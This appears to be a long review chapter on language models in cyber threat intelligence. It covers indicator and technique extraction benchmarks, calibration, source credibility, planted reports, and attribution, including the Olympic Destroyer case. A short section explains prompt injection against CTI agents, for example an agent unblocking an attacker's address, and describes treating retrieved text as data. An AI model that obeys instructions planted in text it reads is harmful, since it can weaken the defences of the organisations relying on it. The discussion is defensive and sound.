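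5. **Validating identifiers.** Software checks that every CVE and technique number exists and carries the right name. This removes invented numbers. But T1566.001 does exist, so the software marks it as valid, and a hurried analyst may take that to mean correct.
6. **Writing STIX.** The converter creates an indicator for the address and links it to HeronLoader. If it leaves out the port and the expiry date, a firewall may block all traffic to that server for years, including traffic to anything harmless that shares it.

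Each of these mistakes misstates the role of something real rather than inventing an address, hash or number, so a check against a database of known identifiers would catch none of them.

### SentinelOne's experiments

SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes a pipeline that the security company built to deal with this problem of roles. A program first strips menus and scripts from a web page, leaving the text. Three extractors, each a language model with its own instructions, then read the whole text. One extracts domains and IP addresses, another extracts hashes, and the third lists the attackers' actions in order and maps each to ATT&CK. Finally, the model links the indicators to the actions that used them, producing a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities and labelled links.

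The extractors' instructions exclude legitimate sites that a report mentions in passing and the hashes of legitimate programs that attackers have abused, like the PDF reader above. For each indicator, the extractors fill in some of 12 further fields, such as what a server was for and whether the attackers owned it or had hijacked it. Ownership affects the response because a SOC can block an attacker's own domain outright, but may prefer to block a single page on a hijacked shop's or clinic's site and check again later.

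SentinelOne tested five models from 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1) on 343 indicators and 1,859 hand-labelled field values. Human analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report to extract the indicators and their fields, and the models took about 3.3 minutes. The slowest model was about six times as fast as the analysts, and the fastest cut the time by more than 97%. SentinelOne puts the overall speed-up at more than 18 times, probably by averaging the five models' separate speed-ups, since 41 divided by 3.3 is only about 12. None of these times includes a person checking the output, and SentinelOne says the faster extraction was somewhat less complete and correct.

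The layout of reports affected the results. Models missed indicators in dense tables, such as those that listed several kinds of hash for the same file in one row. They also did not read images, so they missed the commands and code that many reports show only as screenshots.

The models could leave a field empty when the report gave too little evidence. A stricter rule about evidence produces more empty fields but fewer wrong ones, so the right balance depends on how the team will use the data. The choice of model also matters, because some models guess much more often than others. In tests of factual knowledge that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

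Some fields have no single right answer. If a report lists an address in a bare table and mostly discusses control servers, one analyst will label the address a control server and a stricter one will leave the label empty. SentinelOne therefore accepted more than one answer in such cases. It also found that the same model sometimes switched between the acceptable answers when run again on the same text, even in its least random mode.

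Combining GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped only where they made different mistakes, as they did when identifying the stage of the attack at which an indicator appeared. They tended to be wrong on the same cases when identifying what a server was for, so a vote between them on a server's purpose would mostly confirm shared errors.

SentinelOne chose its own data format over STIX because it wanted fields that match its internal logs. It says companies that exchange data with others are better off with STIX. Nobody else's test data fits the private format, so SentinelOne had to label its own, and other researchers cannot easily compare their results with SentinelOne's.

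Most of the third extractor's scores measure whether the graph is well formed, meaning that its steps contain no loops, technique numbers exist, and sub-techniques sit under the right parent. The false phishing label in the hospital example would pass all of these checks.

### Why techniques are hard to map

Two ATT&CK entries can describe nearly the same act. Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 40 earlier works, give the example of T1547.001 and T1112 (Modify Registry). Both involve changing the registry and differ only in purpose, which even an expert often cannot tell from a single sentence.

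Büchel and colleagues rebuilt the main extraction methods and tested them under the same conditions. Language models and trained classifiers performed best when the methods chose from a short list of techniques known in advance. But when any technique in ATT&CK could appear, as in real reports, an older approach that matches words and grammar with hand-written rules did better than both. The researchers concluded that no method was ready to run without people, and attributed this more to small datasets and ambiguous definitions than to weak models.

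*MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires GPT-4o to support the techniques it identifies with evidence from the report. GPT-4o first breaks the report into single observations, each with an action, an object, a goal and a mechanism, and notes whether the report says the observation happened or only mentions it as background, advice or speculation. Software compares each observation with profiles of 651 techniques written in the same terms and selects likely candidates, along with techniques easily confused with them. GPT-4o then accepts or rejects each candidate, or abstains, and must cite the observations that support it. A final program discards claims whose evidence is inadequate. *CTI2TTP* (2026) similarly proposes many techniques first, then tests each against the nearby text.

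She and her colleagues show why this is needed with a real report on the njRAT worm. The report covers 21 techniques and sub-techniques. GPT-4o with a plain prompt found five of them and added three wrong ones. When the team also gave it descriptions of likely techniques retrieved from ATT&CK, the wrong answers rose to 12, because the model tended to accept whatever was retrieved. An earlier multi-step system, CTIKG, listed a phishing attachment, although the report states that the way in was unknown. It also listed compression of the stolen data, for which there was no evidence.

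Across 55 test reports, MEVINCE reached an F1 of 0.310, with a precision of 0.384 and a recall of 0.302. The best of the 11 other methods, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.264, and plain prompting of GPT-4o reached 0.189. The final check removed 25 wrong techniques but also three right ones. If sub-techniques were counted as correct whenever their parent was right, MEVINCE led the fine-tuned model by only 0.386 to 0.379.

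The best system in this comparison missed about 70% of the listed techniques, and most of its answers were wrong. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because the answer key comes from MITRE's own pages, which may omit behaviour that a report describes, so some "wrong" answers could be right. However, search was a bottleneck, finding only 52.5% of the techniques in the key with 50 candidates per report. The rule-based methods had F1 scores of 0.144 or less, which seems at odds with the results of Büchel and colleagues. This is probably because Büchel and colleagues used data with labels for individual sentences, while She and colleagues scored whole reports.

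Methods identify an attack's techniques more accurately when they draw on several reports about it. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) reran the 29 method variants from the earlier review on 90 reports about three large campaigns and pooled the techniques found in each campaign. This raised F1 by about 26% over single reports, and for most methods the gains had levelled off by 15 reports. The best F1 was 78.6% for the SolarWinds attack but only 54.9% for XZ Utils. Up to a third of the misclassifications confused techniques with similar descriptions. Because of extraction errors, even the best method led to only 77.1% of the security controls that the correct list of techniques would have recommended.

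Haque and colleagues tested only one generative model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o is from the same year. Stronger models may well score higher, but they will not make T1112 and T1547.001 easier to tell apart when a report omits the purpose of the registry change.

### Are language models unreliable for CTI?

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) points out that earlier successes in extraction came from very short texts. Systems with a reported precision of 83% to 89% were given inputs of 18 to 106 words. The paper instead used 350 real reports from an existing public dataset, which averaged 3,009 words and ran to as many as 21,569.

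GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 were asked to extract four things from each report: the group responsible, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the CVEs it exploited and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). The models were tested with a plain prompt, with a few-shot prompt (one that includes some worked examples) and after fine-tuning on 70% of the data. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral, in that order.

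| Item | Plain prompt | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
| Group | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.68 |
| CVEs | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Attack vector | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 |

With a plain prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the CVEs, but around 30% of the CVEs they listed did not belong to the campaign. Mezzi and colleagues attribute these errors to the extra material in long reports, such as mentions of other groups that used the same technique.

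They conclude that examples and fine-tuning do not help much, but their results are mixed. Few-shot prompts improved the CVE scores of all three models, and fine-tuning raised Gemini's score on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87. In the fine-tuning results, GPT-4o and Mistral have identical precision, recall and F1 on every item, and again on all five items in a second experiment. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such identical scores, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

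In the second experiment, the models had to recall facts about a group from memory, given only its name and description. The results were much worse. With a plain prompt, F1 for the CVEs a group had exploited was between 0.08 and 0.19, and the models named the wrong country for 22% to 30% of the groups. This is good evidence against relying on a model for such facts without retrieval.

### Consistency from run to run

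To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues gave each model the same input ten times, with randomness at its lowest setting. They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each run, then an interval for the average of each. For extraction, no interval was wider than 0.03, and most were 0.01 or less. When the models recalled facts from memory, the widest was 0.06.

Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent on this basis, but an average that moves by one or two points in a hundred is fairly stable. The method also doesn't show whether the answer for a single report changes between runs, which an analyst would want to know. Two runs can both get 87 of 100 groups right but fail on different reports. SentinelOne's test comes closer to measuring this because it compares the labels given to the same indicator in different runs.

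### Confidence and calibration

*TRACE-CTI* (2026) points out that an analyst cannot tell from a model's good average score whether to trust a particular answer. A confidence figure might help the analyst decide, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

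Suppose a model extracts 20 CVEs. It gives ten of them a confidence of 90%, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten a confidence of 60%, and six are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's size:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The best possible ECE is zero, but a low ECE doesn't make the confidence figures useful. A model that gave all 20 CVEs a confidence of 65% would have an ECE of zero, because 13 of the 20 are right, but an analyst couldn't use those figures to decide which CVEs to check first.

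Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. With a plain prompt, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.13 for attack vectors to 0.28 for CVEs. Few-shot prompts raised ECE slightly on every item. Fine-tuning lowered it to 0.18 for CVEs but nearly doubled it for campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48. Errors this large make a rule such as "accept everything above 90%" too unreliable to use. The paper also describes the models as overconfident, but ECE can't show this because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

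The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Three models from 2024, each reading a long report in one pass, made too many mistakes for their output to be used in a firewall or patching plan without review, and GPT-4o's confidence figures did not reliably separate good answers from bad ones. The evidence that the models are inconsistent is weak. Mezzi and colleagues did not test human analysts on the same reports, so it is hard to say how much worse the models were than the people they might assist. Their experiments also do not cover triage, summaries or systems that check their own output.

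### A rerun on newer models

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested three newer models on the same collection of reports. Two were cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the third was the flagship GPT-6.1-Sol. On the 93 test reports, the two cheap models found 81% to 98% of the groups, CVEs and attack vectors in the answer key, but their precision was low, between 0.06 and 0.34. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better on CVEs, with a precision of 0.057 and a recall of 0.90.

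Qian's scores are not comparable with those of Mezzi and colleagues, so the two sets don't show that models have got worse since 2024. Qian counted everything the models extracted, although the answer key lists only the main entities of each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, listed about 15 CVEs per report when the key had at most two. Mezzi and colleagues matched on the main entities only.

The rerun also explains the errors. Qian sampled 360 items extracted by the two cheap models and had two other language models judge how each item related to the incident, with a third settling disagreements. After weighting, 65.6% were background mentions, such as another group's earlier attack. Another 19.9% were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no support in the report. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) had already warned that a tool can correctly recognise the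 name of a piece of malware that has no bearing on the report's findings. Three years later, this was still the main problem, and invention was a minor one, at least when the model was given the text.

When Qian asked the models for only the main entities, F1 for groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 with GLM. The CVE scores barely changed, staying near 0.23.

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless. It averaged 80% to 90% or more while only 5% to 32% of the items were correct, and ECE ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. Qian got a better estimate of confidence by running each passage five more times and counting how often each item appeared. For CVEs, this cut ECE to about 0.2 or less, and a reviewer who checked only the 20% of CVEs that appeared most often would have seen 96% of the correct ones.

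The same method can mislead. Among groups, 11 of the 13 top-ranked names were wrong. A group that a report names often will appear in every run, whether or not it carried out the attack, and inserting one false sentence into a report usually changed a confident answer. Qian recommends using such rankings to decide what people review first, but never to judge whether an answer is correct.

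## Judging sources that conflict, repeat each other or are planted

A model can extract every claim in a report correctly and still mislead defenders, because the report may be wrong. A vendor may have misread its evidence, a news site may have repeated another site's mistake, or an attacker may have written the whole report. Before a hospital blocks an address because of a report, someone has to decide how much to trust it.

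### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence staff in NATO and the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) grade the source and the claim separately. Their method, the Admiralty system, dates from around the Second World War, when John Godfrey ran British naval intelligence. They give the source a letter based on its record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the claim a number, from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (improbable). They use F for a source, or 6 for a claim, when they have no basis for judging it.

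Suppose an unknown account on a criminal forum writes that attackers are collecting stolen patient files at 203.0.113.45. The account has no history, so the source gets an F. But a laboratory has separately watched malware send files to that address, and the hospital's own firewall log shows large uploads to it at night. Both observations support the claim, so the claim gets a 1, and the combined grade is F1. With only one scale, an analyst might have rejected the claim because of its source.

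Software can easily mishandle the ratings F and 6. They come last on their scales but mean "unknown", so a program that converts the letters to numbers would rank a new source below one known to be unreliable.

Separate grades also help when reports conflict. Two reliable sources may disagree only because one is out of date. An address that an attacker rented in March may belong to a clinic by June, in which case both reports were right when they came out. A model that favors the more reputable source can then give the wrong answer, so it needs the date of each observation. A later section covers the failures Meng and colleagues measured when reports conflict or go out of date.

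### Circular reporting

A claim is rated 1 only if its sources are independent, and often they are not. In circular reporting, several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from a single original. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes how criminals on web forums have repeatedly announced large data breaches that turned out to be invented, or old leaks presented as new. News media and CTI feeds often repeat such claims before anyone has verified them. An analyst may then find the same breach in a newspaper, a blog and two feeds, all of which go back to one forum post.

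A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that an address belongs to attackers, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a source that investigates an address reports it as malicious 80% of the time if it is malicious and 20% of the time if it is not. Such a report is four times as likely when the claim is true, so each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

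one report: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%

three independent reports: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%

Now suppose that two of the three sites only copied the first. If they would have copied it whether or not it was true, their versions add nothing and the probability stays at 50%. Perhaps they do a little checking, and would republish 90% of true reports and 80% of false ones. Each copy then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125:

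one report and two copies: 1 × 1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 1.27, or 56%

An analyst who mistook the copies for independent reports would be 94% sure of something only slightly more likely than not. If the hospital automatically blocked every address rated above 90%, it would block this one.

### Models that count agreement

Retrieval makes this mistake more likely. A search system usually returns the documents most similar to the question, so copies of the same report tend to be returned together. They can fill most of the model's input and leave no room for the one page that corrects them. A second model doesn't protect against this if it reads the same documents.

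*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris) describes VeraCTI, a tool that depends partly on such counting. It uses a language model to estimate how likely a report is to be false, based partly on how many matching articles a web search finds and how relevant they are. In the paper's example, VeraCTI reaches the correct verdict on a genuine report about CVE-2023-50164, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts, and lists six pages as corroboration from "multiple independent and reputable sources". But two of the six are from the same news site, and at least two others are mainly about a different flaw, so the verdict has less support than the list suggests.

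Before counting sources, the analyst could trace each claim to its origin by finding out who first observed it, when and how. Five pages that rely on one vendor's blog post would then count as one source. In the calculation above, the analyst's 94% would fall to 50%. The analyst would also know to look for someone else who has examined the address, or to check the hospital's own logs.

Tracing which reports drew on others is hard to automate. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AuthRank* that companies' CTI collections rarely record these links. Even where a citation exists, the newer report may cite the older one to refute it. Shared wording or an identical list of hashes can reveal a copy, but a language model can reword a report in seconds, so different wording is weak evidence that a report is independent.

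### Planted reports and indicators

Attackers can also plant false material where defenders will collect it. A false report may lead a SOC to chase a nonexistent threat or underestimate a real one. Misleading indicators can corrupt the databases that other tools rely on or make harmless addresses look malicious. McAfee's researchers described a case where someone uploaded altered versions of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, and detection systems that used VirusTotal's data then classified the altered files as that ransomware. Attackers also leave false evidence about their own identity, which the next section covers.

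Confirmed cases of attackers poisoning CTI platforms rarely become public, according to Shafee and colleagues, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In an early experiment from 2021, a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County trained GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, on security texts and had it write false versions of real reports. One of these placed the Chinese group APT41 in Moscow. Ten security professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, each judged 28 true and 28 false texts without looking anything up.

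They accepted 220 of the 280 false texts (79%) and 206 of the 280 true ones (74%), so they could not tell the two kinds apart. The team reports their accuracy as 36.8%, but these counts give 47.5%, close to chance. Analysts at work can search for other evidence, so the experiment probably overstates how often they would be fooled. It does show that fluent, technical prose was already a poor sign of truth five years ago. The team also ran a false text through software that builds a knowledge graph, and the graph's entry on the SolarWinds hack gained attack steps that never happened.

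In 2025, Shafee and colleagues tested whether automated filters would stop messages that sounded like security warnings but had no real security content. GPT-4o wrote 11,074 of them, and three professionals removed the 1,340 that did not sound right. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the rest as security-related, ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%, and ChatGPT-5-mini accepted 68%.

These figures measure only how well a filter recognizes security-related text. A filter with a perfect score could still accept a false warning about a real product, since that warning is security-related. The two general models are also old, and one is a small version, so the figures give little idea of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

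In a second experiment, Shafee and colleagues simulated a SOC that retrains its classifier on messages its analysts have approved. They added 9,402 of the fakes to the training data over seven rounds. F1 stayed above 0.9 until about 4,500 fakes had gone in, then fell to 0.57 by the end. The number of genuine warnings the classifier missed rose from 734 to 5,537. The researchers assumed that analysts would approve every fake, which is pessimistic. The professionals in the study knew the messages were fake and judged only whether they sounded convincing, whereas an analyst handling a real alert might check whether the product exists.

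### Instructions hidden in collected text

An agent that reads web pages, forum posts or log files is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the language model treats as an instruction, possibly where a human reader would not notice it. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of words and has no completely reliable way of telling them apart.

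As with an agent's other mistakes, the damage depends on its permissions. An agent with access to the firewall might unblock an attacker's address. Mezzi and colleagues mention prompt injection but did not test it, arguing that the models caused big enough security problems without an attacker.

False text can also misdirect an agent without giving it instructions. Jia and colleagues note that an agent chooses its next search partly based on what it has just read, so one planted page early on can lead it to others.

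### Systems that assess credibility

Several research systems use language models to check CTI as well as extract it. *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares new reports with a knowledge graph built from older ones. Each node in the graph is a paragraph, and links join paragraphs that are adjacent, share keywords or have similar meanings. A language model splits the new report into small claims about who attacked, how and when. It then searches the graph for relevant facts and judges each claim separately, so that a true statement about the attacker cannot make a false date seem credible.

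Wu and colleagues tested this on CTI-200, a dataset of 1,000 reports they built themselves. The reports are in 200 groups of five. Each group covers one attacker and has one report to check and four to use as evidence. KGV reached an F1 of 0.981, compared with 0.924 for GPT-4 alone. When they removed the graph from KGV, its F1 fell to 0.918.

The test treats the four evidence reports as reliable, which leaves out the hardest part of the job, because a SOC does not know in advance which reports to trust. The false claims were written by a language model and then edited by people, and they may be easier to spot than a skilled attacker's. Some of the results for rival systems can't be right. One has a precision of 0.791, a recall of 0.740 and an F1 of 0.817, but F1 always lies between precision and recall.

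*LRCTI* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5-turbo to reduce a report to a short claim and search for evidence. The model then judges whether the claim is credible, or answers that there is not enough information. If there is not enough information, the system rewrites the claim and searches again. It also multiplies the model's confidence by 0.7, because models tend to be overconfident, and repeats the search if the result is low. Three rounds of searching worked best, and further rounds sometimes made the results slightly worse.

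LRCTI scored an F1 of 0.909 on CTI-200, averaged over credible and non-credible reports, compared with 0.782 for GPT-3.5-turbo alone. On PolitiFact, a set of political news stories, the scores were 0.861 and 0.567. The CTI-200 score is hard to compare with KGV's because Wu and colleagues give GPT-3.5 alone an F1 of 0.886 on the same dataset. They also describe 800 of its 1,000 reports as reliable, whereas Tang and colleagues count 453 as not credible.

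LRCTI also merges reports about the same event into one record before it searches. This stops copies from outweighing a single report that contradicts them, but it could also hide the disagreement.

Janku and colleagues tested VeraCTI on a harder mix of 50 genuine reports, 50 invented by language models and 50 genuine ones with altered details. F1 was 0.95 on the invented reports but only 0.79 on the altered ones. A capable attacker would have good reason to alter a real report, since most of its content would still pass checks. VeraCTI also wrongly flagged six of the 50 genuine reports. Its mistakes often involved new threats that few other sources had covered.

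AuthRank, the system Jia and colleagues built, scores documents instead of claims. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Since CTI reports seldom link to one another, a language model compares pairs of similar documents and creates a link from the later one to the earlier one if it seems to continue the same discussion. With n documents in the collection, each document's score is:

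authority = 0.15/n + 0.85 × (the sum of the authority passed on by later documents that link to it)

The system divides each document's authority among the documents it links to, according to the strength of the links. It then lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well. For each question, it retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

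On a general question-answering dataset with one to five planted documents per question, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. For CTI, Jia and colleagues tested only five questions, each with ten planted passages. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search returned only planted passages. Jia and colleagues give no results for these five questions without AuthRank, so it is unclear how much it helped. A model may well know from its training that the group Cozy Bear is Russian, for example, and could answer correctly without AuthRank despite the planted passages.

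A further test did compare the model's answers with and without AuthRank. An imaginary attacker published a blog post vouching for a domain before using the domain in an attack. Without AuthRank, the model concluded from this one post that the domain was harmless, but with AuthRank it replied that it did not know, which was the right answer given the evidence.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that AuthRank also marks down genuine reports of new threats, and they did not measure how often. Their attacker did not know about the scoring system, but a real one might publish posts that support one another. Circular reporting could have the same effect without an attacker. If ten sites expand on a vendor's mistaken report, their articles may raise its authority even though no writer checked it.

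*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* argues that results on structured benchmarks don't reliably predict performance in operational CTI work. The claim is a little too broad, but it fits these systems well because their best scores come from small, tidy datasets, and the one test with many planted CTI passages had only five questions.

### Defences and their gaps

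A team can store a provenance record with each claim, showing who made the observation, when, and which sites it passed through. STIX has optional fields for an object's creator and for outside references. Good records prevent double counting and let analysts withdraw everything that came from a source they no longer trust. Analysts still have to judge whether the original claim is true, because even a perfect record may lead back to a post an attacker wrote.

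**Source diversity.** A team can require different kinds of evidence before it acts, such as a laboratory's analysis together with the hospital's own logs. An outsider who can publish twenty blog posts cannot easily change those logs, although an intruder already inside the network might. This requirement delays action, because a new attack often has only one source of evidence at first. A fixed list of trusted sources avoids the delay, but Shafee and colleagues warn that such lists go out of date and that attackers can compromise a trusted source.

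**Treating retrieved text as data.** Developers can mark off retrieved text and tell the model to analyse it without following any instructions it contains. The model may still follow them, so a safer design also denies the agent that reads outside text any tools that can make changes, such as altering a firewall rule. That agent can still repeat a false statement from a page to an analyst, with a link to the source.

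## Attributing an attack to an actor

After a SOC has established what happened in an attack, someone will want to know who did it. Sometimes the answer hardly matters, since a hospital has to patch its mail server whoever broke in. But the hospital has to move faster if the intruders belong to a group that usually deploys ransomware a few days after stealing files. A government that wants to impose sanctions needs a name it can defend in public.

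People use the word attribution for four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These intrusions belong together | Rare features in common, such as the same unpublished malware or servers rented from one account | Two customers of the same malware seller look like one attacker |
| This named group did it | Equally rare links to the group's earlier attacks, and a clear idea of what the group's name covers | The link is a tool or trick that others have copied |
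| These people did it | Evidence of identity, such as payment records, seized computers or intercepted messages | Someone else was using the account |
| This state is responsible | Evidence that these people work for the state, or acted on its instructions or under its direction or control | The attackers live in a country and keep its office hours but have no tie to its government |

Security companies can often support the first two claims from their own data. The other two tend to need subpoenas, wiretaps or informants, so they mostly come from governments. Careful companies separate the first claim from the second. Mandiant labels a new set of related intrusions with a number prefixed UNC, for "uncategorized", and attaches it to a named group only if it finds stronger links.

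### The Diamond Model

Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published the Diamond Model in 2013, and many analysts use it to decide whether intrusions belong together. It treats each step of an attack as an event with four corners: an adversary uses a capability (such as malware) over some infrastructure (such as a server) against a victim. The analyst fills in the corners that the evidence supports, then uses those to search for the others. Analysts call this pivoting.

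In the invented HeronLoader case, the victim is the hospital, the capability is HeronLoader, the infrastructure is 203.0.113.45, and the adversary is unknown. Suppose the SOC looks up what else has contacted that address and finds a dental clinic in another city. The clinic's logs contain a second suspicious domain, and a search for that domain turns up another copy of HeronLoader, which somebody uploaded to VirusTotal in May. The SOC now has a cluster of three events, which is a good result even though it still has no idea who is behind them. But if the address belongs to a company that rents cheap servers to thousands of customers, the clinic may have nothing to do with the hospital, which also casts doubt on everything the SOC found through the clinic's logs.

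The model also divides the adversary into the operator, who carries out the attack, and the customer, who benefits from it. They may be the same person, or the operator may be a contractor and the customer a ministry.

### Competing hypotheses

The Diamond Model organises the links between events but gives no rule for weighing them. Many analysts weigh them using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. *Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026) describes how the analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and relies mostly on evidence that contradicts an explanation. This goes against the natural habit of picking a favourite suspect and collecting whatever fits.

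Suppose the SOC has three suspects: Grey Lantern, a second invented group called Salt Harrier, and some group that nobody has named yet.

| Evidence | Grey Lantern | Salt Harrier | Unnamed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruders used Cobalt Strike | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| They abused the PDF reader that Grey Lantern abused in 2023 | Fits | Fits, since the trick is public | Fits, since the trick is public |
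| HeronLoader contains an unpublished encryption routine from Salt Harrier's older malware | Hard to explain | Fits | Hard to explain |
| Six weeks have passed without a ransom demand | Hard to explain, since Grey Lantern has always made one | Fits | Fits |

Anyone can buy Cobalt Strike or find a pirated copy, so its use doesn't help distinguish between the suspects. The PDF reader looks like evidence against Grey Lantern mainly because somebody published a report about the 2023 attack. A language model whose data includes that report but little about Salt Harrier may well name Grey Lantern as the attacker.

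A little arithmetic shows the difference between the tool and the routine. Suppose each suspect starts with a one in three chance of being responsible, and each uses Cobalt Strike in 60% of its attacks. The probability for Salt Harrier doesn't move:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60) = 0.33

Now suppose the encryption routine appears in 50% of Salt Harrier's attacks and would appear in only 2% of attacks by either of the others:

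0.50 / (0.50 + 0.02 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93

If the routine's source code leaked last year, and the others would now use it 30% of the time, the result is much weaker:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30) ≈ 0.45

The case against Salt Harrier therefore depends almost entirely on whether the routine is still private, so an analyst should check that before looking for more evidence.

Heuer thought that "more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable" by hand. Evron proposes to hold thousands at once. Each is a graph of the observations that a defender would expect from one actor or campaign. A language model builds the graphs from written reports and helps judge matches, while software continuously scores incoming data against all of them. Evidence that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its standing, but missing evidence does not, because the defender's sensors may simply have failed to record it. The items in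 each graph have weights:

weight = −log(how often the item appears in the defender's ordinary traffic)

This approach suits detection better than attribution. Cobalt Strike is rare in a hospital's ordinary traffic, so it would get a high weight in every hypothesis that includes it. That weight would help the SOC notice an attack but not identify the attacker. Evron leaves attribution to people and gives no detection or false alarm rates from real networks.

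### Few groups have a signature

Real groups often have nothing like Salt Harrier's private routine. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) searched two public catalogues, ATT&CK and Malpedia, for behaviour that only one group uses. Only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK (34%) had a technique that no other group used. The registry Run key technique that HeronLoader uses (T1547.001) appears in the profiles of 50 groups, and getting a user to open a malicious file (T1204.002) appears in 79, more than half.

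Software was more distinctive. In ATT&CK, 73% of the groups had a tool or piece of malware that no other group used, but in Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, 24% did. Saha and colleagues attribute the gap to reporting that concentrates on famous groups and provides little detail about the others. When they combined both catalogues and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the underlying reports, 516 of the 807 groups (64%) still had nothing unique.

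The true figure could be higher or lower. Some behaviour looks unique only because nobody has reported another group using it, and some little-known groups surely have habits that nobody has written down. The count also covers only single behaviours, but a combination can be rare even when all its parts are common. Evron gives the example of intruders who reset a user's second login factor, add a new identity provider and loosen an access policy, in that order.

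### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the stadium's Wi-Fi, the televisions in the press centre and the official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Cisco's Talos team named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Within days, researchers had found reasons in the code to suspect three countries. Its method of wiping files resembled that of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and one file name resembled names used in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which researchers had blamed on Lazarus. The security company Intezer found fragments of code that also appeared in tools from two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT10. The way the malware stole passwords and spread through a network resembled NotPetya, a destructive attack that the US and British governments publicly blamed on the Russian military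 that month.

The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools leave a small record of the tools and versions used, called the Rich header, in the programs they build. Kaspersky's researchers found that the header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the one in a Lazarus file, and matched no other file in their collection, harmless or malicious.

Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist until years later. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's malware to mislead investigators.

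A system that matched surface features would have attributed the attack to Lazarus with a very high score, because an exact match with only one group is the strongest evidence of this kind. Adding the wiping method and the file name would have raised the score further. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could also have failed, unless the hypotheses included "someone imitating Lazarus". The header is equally consistent with Lazarus and with an imitator, so an analyst could tell them apart only by thinking to check whether the header contradicts the code.

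After the forgery was exposed, researchers still had to identify the attacker. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, started from the malicious Word documents in the attackers' phishing emails and traced the servers behind them to a domain the FBI had linked to the 2016 intrusions into US election systems. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this attack and several others. Researchers call the unit Sandworm. Britain blamed the GRU the same day. The public case for all four claims took 32 months to build, and the charges have not been tested at trial.

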